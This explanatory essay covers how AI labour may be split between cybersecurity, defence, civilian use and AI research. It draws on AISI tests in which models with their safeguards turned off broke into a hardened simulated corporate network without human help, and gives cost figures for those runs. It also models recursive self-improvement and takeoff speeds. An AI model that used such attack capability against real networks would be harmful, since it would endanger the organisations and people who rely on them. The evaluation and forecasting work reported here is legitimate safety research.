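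A recent test suggests how cheap AI attacks might become. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in during every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the median cost at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

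However, breaking into a real company would probably cost more than $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits: no person or AI responded to the intrusion, the network was small and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI expects a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

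GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, 2,000 hours of defensive work, the amount an employee works in a year, would cost about $22,000.

Defenders are already fixing many more security flaws than before. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

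It is less clear how much attacks have increased. In early November, officials had not seen the exploitation of flaws rise in line with discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Some of these attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

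The AI labour needed to fix software flaws depends on how many exist and how fast programmers create new ones. If, hypothetically, important software contained 50 million flaws and an AI worker could fix 100 a year, fixing them all would take 500,000 worker-years. Demand would then fall to the labour needed to fix flaws in new software. But AI also writes a lot of new software, which could keep the number of flaws high.

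The need for human checks may limit this work more than the supply of AI does. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). An attacker loses little if AI crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital could lose access to patient records if AI makes a bad change to its systems. The hospital will therefore want someone to check the changes first.

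Companies may also buy too little of some kinds of protection and too much of others. Fixing a security flaw in Linux protects everyone who uses it, so no single user has a reason to pay for all the fixes that would be worth making. Stronger security on one company's network may only divert attackers to other companies, which then need stronger security too.

### Early access and the move to new cryptography

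Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including companies that maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. That would pay for up to 2,000 AI workers for a year at $50,000 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went first to a small number of organisations that the US government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

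Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a model of similar ability. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and the gap was smaller in later tests. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. Defenders who expect a lead of only a few months have a reason to use many AI workers at once.

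Cryptography may create a similar rush. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer US standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers. Both will move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years.

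An organisation replacing its old cryptography has to find every program and device that uses it, install the replacement, and test that everything still works together. AI workers could do much of this. If the world's organisations needed a million worker-years of AI labour (an invented figure), they would employ 200,000 AI workers at a time to finish in five years, or 2 million to finish in six months. The faster schedule would raise peak demand for AI labour without changing the total. That pace might not be possible, however, because some devices need new hardware and some systems can change only when their users and suppliers change too.

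### How many AI workers could security budgets pay for?

Military spending on AI is still small compared with what AI labour could eventually cost. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other vehicles. A self-flying drone does a pilot's work, but it can run on a small onboard chip rather than in a data centre. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed much smaller contracts for language models, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, these would pay for at most 16,000 AI workers for one year at $50,000 each.

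China's official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan ($275 billion), but the government does not publish how much of this goes to AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is too old to show how the two countries compare now.

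The United States is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its scattered drone programmes. Officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs approval from Congress, although the officials wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. One of the command's aims is "winning the cost exchange", which in practice means using cheap drones against expensive weapons. If rivals build cheap drones too, the contest model suggests that both sides will have many more drones but neither will gain much advantage.

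Total security budgets are a better guide to future demand for AI labour than today's AI contracts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that world military spending in 2024 was about $2.7 trillion. Gartner, a market research firm, forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on cybersecurity in 2026. The table uses the illustrative assumption that a tenth of the military spending and half of the cybersecurity spending go to AI labour.

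| Field | Spending on AI labour | AI workers at $50,000 | AI workers at $12,500 | AI workers at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $270 billion | 5.4 million | 21.6 million | 54 million |
| Cybersecurity | $120 billion | 2.4 million | 9.6 million | 24 million |
| Total | $390 billion | 7.8 million | 31.2 million | 78 million |

At $50,000 per AI worker, defence and cybersecurity would together employ about 6% of the 140 million AI workers at the low end of Epoch AI's supply estimate. At $12,500, they would employ about 4% of the 700 million at the high end. So in peacetime, the two fields might employ around one AI worker in twenty.

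A major war could greatly raise this share. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40% of its output on the military. To prepare for such a war, an army could reserve the right to take over civilian chips in an emergency. This would be much cheaper than buying its own chips and leaving most of them idle in peacetime.

### Priority without a higher bid

Ordinary buyers have to outbid some other customers to get scarce chips, but a government can use the law to get its orders filled first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, US presidents have been able to make companies fill defence orders before others. The government still pays for what it buys, but other customers have to wait.

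Giving the government priority for chips can cost the economy more than the government pays. Suppose a chip rents for $30,000 a year, and the government's order delays a hospital that would have gained $60,000 from it. If the government had bid for the chip in the market, it would have displaced a customer who gained only about $30,000.

The US measures of June 2026 mainly concerned who could use the best models first. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The government helps choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences.

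The order also directs some AI labour to users that could not easily outbid richer buyers. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. But the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

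Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay". It also bars suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The law firm Crowell (2026) notes that agencies must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy. A developer that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it.

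On 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone (Foreign Policy in Focus, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). An official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

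The government thus kept two of the world's best models from every civilian customer without buying any of their labour. Anthropic could still run older models on the chips, but the highest-quality AI labour was off the market for a time, and presumably unavailable to Anthropic's own researchers too.

Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approval process "opaque" and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. It is unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

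The legal limits are uncertain as well. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing unless Congress had authorised it. However, a developer may accept a delay of a few weeks rather than spend months in court while rivals win its customers. The state could therefore have more influence over AI labour than its formal powers give it, whether it uses that influence for national defence or to slow AI research deliberately.

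### Does security demand slow civilian growth?

Chips that work for an army can't work for a factory at the same time. But if the total supply is growing quickly, civilian users soon have as many chips as they would have had without the army's demand. If security takes a share *s* of all compute, and compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, civilian use falls behind by

delay = ln[1 / (1 − *s*)] / *g*

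The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which makes *g* about 1.19. At that rate, a 5% security share would set civilian users back by about 16 days, and a 50% share by seven months. If compute grew by only 20% a year, even a 5% share would set them back by more than three months.

The delay is this short only if security demand doesn't also slow the growth of compute. When an army rents AI workers at market prices, the developer can spend the money on new chips, just as it could if the customer were a bank. But the army's AI workers don't produce goods that can be sold to pay for the next order, so the government has to tax or borrow. If this reduces investment in chip factories or power plants, the loss of compute grows each year.

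Military demand has sometimes helped create a civilian industry. The US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits American companies made in 1962, according to John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor business. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to under $3, and most circuits went to customers other than the government. The early orders gave manufacturers experience and income when few private companies would pay $50 for a circuit.

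In 2026, private buyers already want more advanced AI chips than manufacturers can make, so military orders would mostly take chips from other customers. Handing old military chips to civilians later would not help much, because if the world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, all the chips running today would provide only about 3% of it in three years. Military money could do more for civilian growth if it paid for chip factories and power stations, which last much longer than chips.

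Official statistics could hide some of the cost, because national accounts value military services at what they cost to provide. If two rivals each spent an additional $100 billion on AI workers, measured world output could rise by up to $200 billion, even if the workers' efforts offset each other.

The case for helping the civilian economy is stronger for cybersecurity than for defence. A bank that can't protect its AI workers from attackers won't let them move customers' money, however cheap they are. If a million AI workers who repair software make it safe to use another ten million in banks and hospitals, the repair work adds far more to output than you would expect from its share of compute.

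## How does the share of AI labour in AI research change the speed of AI progress?

When banks, hospitals and armies rent more AI workers, fewer chips are left for AI research. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much an extra AI worker would add to that research, and on whether better software can make up for the missing chips.

### The software feedback loop

Suppose AI researchers find a way to do the same work with half as much computing. Their developer can then run twice as many of them on the same chips, and they can look for the next improvement. This is the software feedback loop. It can still slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and later ones take more work. A simple equation includes both effects:

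growth rate of *A* = *k* × (*sCA*)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by the research work done per unit of compute. *C* is the total amount of compute and *s* is the research share, so *sCA* is the effective number of AI researchers. The constant *k* sets the units. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from an equation of this form, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe innovation in general.

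The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, the same number of researchers make progress 29% more slowly each time the software level doubles.

With fixed chips and a fixed research share, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. In this invented example, *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5. Doubling the software level doubles the number of AI researchers, but maintaining the old pace takes only 78% more (2^(0.5/0.6) = 1.78), so progress speeds up. If *β* were 0.7, maintaining the pace would take 125% more researchers, which is more than the doubling supplies, and progress would slow down. Carl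 Shulman's guess of 25% to 35% more effort for each doubling implies a much stronger feedback loop than either value of *β*.

Progress in the example accelerates gently. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so if the first takes six months, the tenth takes a little over three. In that case, the equation implies that software would become infinitely good after seven and a half years, but real software would reach the limits of its hardware first.

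### What the research share changes

A lower research share, *s*, slows the loop at every stage. The pace is proportional to *s*^*λ*, so with *λ* = 0.6, cutting *s* from 66% to 20% roughly halves the pace, since (20/66)^0.6 = 0.49. The table compares the two shares if the first doubling at 66% takes six months.

| | Research share of 66% | Research share of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software | 6 months | 12.3 months |
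| Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | 3.7 years | 7.6 years |
| Pace after ten doublings, compared with the start | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 93% | 93% |

Progress takes twice as long at the lower share, but it accelerates in the same way. A constant share does not affect whether *λ* is larger than *β*.

A research share of about 20% is realistic for the world as a whole. The five largest developers had roughly 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so if they used 60% of it for research, their research took up about 23% of the world's AI compute. Making up for a cut in the research share from 66% to 20% would require 3.3 times as much compute, which is about one year's growth at the recent rate.

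A rising research share adds some acceleration of its own. On fixed chips,

growth of the pace = *λ* × growth rate of *s* + (*λ* − *β*) × growth rate of *A*

Suppose software is doubling once a year and *β* is 0.7, which means that progress would slow down if the share of AI labour used for AI research stayed constant. If developers raise that share from 20% to 66% over three years, the pace of progress at first increases by about 17% a year. Once the share stops rising, the pace starts to fall by around 10% a year. An observer during those three years could easily mistake the effect of reallocating labour for a self-sustaining feedback loop. Because the share can't exceed 100%, raising it from 20% can never make progress more than 2.6 times as fast.

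### How strong is the loop?

Researchers usually estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, called the return to research, because it is easier to measure than either exponent. When progress is steady, the growth in research effort just offsets ideas getting harder to find, and the return equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The loop accelerates if the return is above 1.

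In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading developers has grown 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous annual growth rate for efficiency by that for staff gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including two from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision.

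| Estimate | Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson), 2025 | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden), 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
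| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so these estimates don't show whether the loop would accelerate. They may also be too high, because developers were buying many more chips during the same years, and Tadepalli's method attributes any progress from the extra chips to the staff.

Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that this could be a large problem. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language model training between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 that doesn't depend on size. If only progress that doesn't depend on size continued on fixed chips, the return would be about 0.1 and the loop would quickly die out. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have looked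 for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, developers might find different methods.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must keep learning to do new kinds of research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do half of the tasks and people had to do the rest, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as productive. To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under an assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

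By this estimate, AI is learning new tasks fast enough for progress to accelerate, and slow efficiency gains are the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Progress accelerated by itself in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are poor and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

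### Can AI researchers do without more experiments?

The simple equation leaves out experiments, but research effort depends on both the number of researchers, *L*, and how much compute they have for experiments, *E*. A common way to combine them is

research effort = [½*E*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. The equal weights are an illustration. The table shows how many times research effort increases when a developer gets more AI researchers but no more compute for experiments.

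| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. More researchers can improve the experiments only so much, as in a drug laboratory. With an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited researchers would raise research effort fivefold, which would make progress only 2.6 times as fast if *λ* is 0.6. Progress would later slow down again because ideas would still get harder to find.

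The elasticity also affects how a developer should use its research chips. Suppose it splits them evenly between AI researchers and experiments, and better software then cuts the compute each AI researcher needs by 99%, while experiments need as much as before. If the elasticity is 0.7, the developer should reduce the researchers' share to a fifth of the chips. If it is 2.58, the researchers should get nearly all of them. A developer that uses 60% of all its chips for research could therefore be running a huge AI workforce or mostly experiments.

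Erdil and Barnett used the 0.7 figure, which comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing and describes how easily factories replace workers with machines, in their Epoch AI essay on broad automation. They argued that an elasticity this low would stop a software-only acceleration before AI software became ten times as efficient. They also noted that, of the fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in both experimental compute and software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as they acknowledged, doesn't show how well researchers could replace experiments.

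Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies to this argument. There are good reasons to doubt that an estimate from factories applies to AI research. A machine operator can't produce much without a machine, whereas a good researcher can often learn the same thing from a smaller experiment. Others imagine a company whose researchers all thought ten times more slowly. Most people would expect it to fall far behind even with the same chips, so it would be surprising if researchers who thought ten times faster made little difference.

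Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' labour in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and developers responded by using far more compute per employee, as expected if the two are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58.

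However, AI models also became much larger, so testing an idea on a model near the frontier took more compute. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a developer could run instead of how much compute it had. Each of these experiments became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

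More efficient software doesn't get around this limit. It lets a developer run an old experiment with less compute, but the developer also uses it to train a better frontier model. Experiments near the new frontier then need as much compute as before. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when the elasticity is below 1, progress on fixed compute can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find over time. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

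The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. They include only 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute, which suggests that experiments used much more than Whitfill and Wu assumed. This error would matter little if the true ratio were the same every year, but could badly distort the second result if the ratio changed.

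The disagreement is mostly about whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones, a question Josephson considers crucial in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If they do, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute, and the elasticity of 2.58 is closer to the truth. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, the estimate near zero is more relevant. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted by Inference Magazine, made an offhand guess that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much compute, which suggests that experiments were a serious limit at the time.

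The elasticity may also change as AI improves. Whitfill suggests it could start above 1 and later fall below it, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then gradually stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way this could happen. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut total compute by 45%, but even eliminating its compute use entirely would cut the total by only 50%. After that, moving more AI workers into research wouldn't help until they learned to improve the other process.

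### How takeoff models treat the research share

Takeoff models use equations like these to forecast how fast AI will improve. Three of the best-known models treat the share of AI labour in AI research differently, even though they come from overlapping groups of researchers.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy covers the whole economy. It assumes that the fractions of money and compute going to AI training and research rise over time, and faster once AI does enough work for investors to notice. The model optimises how workers and compute are divided among tasks, but the user sets how quickly investment in research grows. According to Inference Magazine's summary, the model results in a four-year gap between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them. Faster growth in the research share would shorten this gap. The effect would end when the share reached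 its limit, and later acceleration would have to come from better software or more chips.

In 2025 work for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled only the software loop. Their model holds compute fixed and starts when AI has taken over all AI research. They concluded that the loop would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not more than ten. The model doesn't optimise the research share, which matters mainly because it changes the initial speed-up when AI takes over. By the simple equation above, a developer that used 20% of its compute for research instead of 66% would get about half the initial speed-up, and progress that would have taken one year would take two.

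The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, separates coding from judgement in its current model. Coders and compute together determine how many experiments a developer can run, so giving more chips to AI coders helps less and less unless experiments also get more chips. The model takes the growth of compute for each purpose as given, and optimises how people and AI divide the coding. The developer's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from them. An AI with much better taste than any person could speed up progress a great deal with the same experiments, a possibility that Tadepalli's model leaves out. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI R&D in about 2032.

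None of the three models calculates which research share would be most profitable for a developer. The user has to change the share by hand to see what would happen if customers suddenly offered much more for AI labour.

In the simple equation, the share affects only the pace, because AI does all the research. While people and experiments still contribute, the share can also decide whether progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model,

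percentage rise in research effort per index point ≈ 100 × *γ* × *S*

where *S* is the share of R&D spending that pays for running AI researchers. The number *γ* shows how much one more point adds compared with running more copies, and earlier studies imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress accelerates by itself if one more point raises research effort by at least 15%. The threshold is 15% because gaining a point takes software that is about 15% more efficient, which requires about 15% more research effort if the return to research is 1. To reach the threshold, a developer would have to spend about half its R&D budget on running AI researchers if *γ* is 0.3, and even the whole budget would fall slightly short if *γ* is 0.15. If the developer spent 5% of its budget this way, a point would raise research effort by at most 1.5%.

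How a developer allocates its budget therefore matters more than the simple equation implies. Moving money from salaries and experiments to AI researchers would strengthen the feedback loop, as long as the AI researchers were worth what they cost. The equation may also understate the loop's strength, because it doesn't separately count software improvements that let each chip run more AI researchers.

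### How much does AI speed up AI research in 2026?

AI developers greatly increased their own use of AI in 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth.

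If an hour of an agent's work were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times as much research labour as without AI. With *λ* at 0.6, progress would be 2.3 times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments were 0.7, and OpenAI had no more compute for experiments, progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller still, because a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

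OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Help from AI agents could explain this, but so could OpenAI's compute, which also grew a lot over the same period. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than measures like this one, and expects compute to become a more important limit as AI takes over other parts of the work.

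Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the amount of code and not its quality. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

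People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR found that AI had made experienced programmers slower, though they thought it had sped them up. AI has improved greatly since then, and technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's employees may have gained more because they had better models, or they may have overestimated the benefit more than other workers.

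The share of research that AI leads has also risen quickly. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale for AI research tasks, meaning AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The share had been under 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), and Claude did none of the work fully on its own. Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, but used Claude to judge how much of each task AI had done. A task that AI leads may also take just as long as before if it has to wait for an experiment.

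AI does best when researchers give it a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, Claude agents worked on a safety problem in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

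It is harder to test how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest alternatives. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This is good evidence that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

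Making researchers faster speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, and estimates of how much smaller vary widely. Anthropic estimated that its staff would have to become roughly 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress, about ten times the gain they had seen. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough, and puts the figure for the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. The last column extends each estimate to a fourfold speed-up in progress, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed.

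| Source | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times |

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of speed-up. Anthropic's employees answered a question about how much they produce, while Redwood Research's estimate is for people who do each step faster. An employee who runs several agents at once may finish four times as many tasks but still wait just as long for each result, so the employees' speed-up in Redwood Research's sense was probably below four.

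According to Cunningham and colleagues, even a fourfold gain would have been too small for progress to accelerate by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on Epoch's index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while reaching the 15% threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so newer models could still reach the threshold.

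The threshold depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold that covers all the methods developers use. With tenfold improvement and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would be only about 7%. A fourfold gain since early 2025 would then be enough for progress to accelerate by itself, but a twofold gain, or about 4% per point, would not.

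Outsiders have had little chance to check the developers' figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually close access to its work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Developers also don't publish what share of their R&D spending goes to running AI researchers, the *S* in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. It can't be inferred from OpenAI's 100-fold increase either, which could have taken the share of research compute from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

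## How does investment in chips, power and robots change economic doubling times?

Better software gets more work out of existing chips. An economy can also add AI workers by building more chips, power plants to run them, and robots to do physical work. The speed of this expansion depends on how much of its output the economy invests and how much each new machine produces.

### When factories can make workers

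Most machines need people, so adding machines alone brings smaller and smaller gains. In a standard economic model where capital earns 35% of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 27%. Eventually a country has so many machines that all its investment goes on replacing the ones that wear out. After that, it can grow only through more workers or better technology.

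AI workers and robots would change this, because investment could then add workers as well as machines. Twice as many of both produce about twice as much, so each dollar invested keeps earning the same return. In that case,

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new capital, which here includes chips and robots. Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The table shows three invented cases, each with 5% depreciation.

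| Saving rate | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | $0.33 | 11.7% | 6 years |
| 50% | $1 | 45% | 1.5 years |

Growth in the first case is close to today's. Doubling the saving rate more than triples growth, because depreciation stays the same. In the last case, each dollar of capital also produces about four times as much as it does in today's world economy.

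Chips lose value much faster than buildings. If chips lost 30% a year and made up a third of all capital, average depreciation would be about 13%, and the doubling time in the last case would be 1.9 years.

Growth also depends on what the AI workers make. Suppose an economy has $300 billion of capital and produces $100 billion a year, of which it invests $25 billion. Better software then raises output to $125 billion a year with the same chips. If the additional AI workers all make consumption goods, such as films and clothes, investment stays at $25 billion, so after the one-time rise, output keeps growing at 3.3% a year. If they make chips, power plants and robots instead, investment doubles to $50 billion and growth rises to 11.7%.

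After ten years, output would be about $174 billion in the first case and $401 billion in the second, assuming the shares invested stay the same. People would consume less at first if the AI workers made capital goods, but more after about three and a half years.

### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) weighs three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak.

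One argument is that a larger economy can pay for more research, which makes all its workers and machines more productive. Growth then speeds up by itself if

*b* + *r* > 1

where *b* is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more capital, including AI workers, and *r* is the return to research for the whole economy. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data imply that *r* is about 0.32, far below most estimates for AI software. But growth would still accelerate if *b* were above 0.68, and *b* would be about 1 if AI could do all work and land and energy were plentiful.

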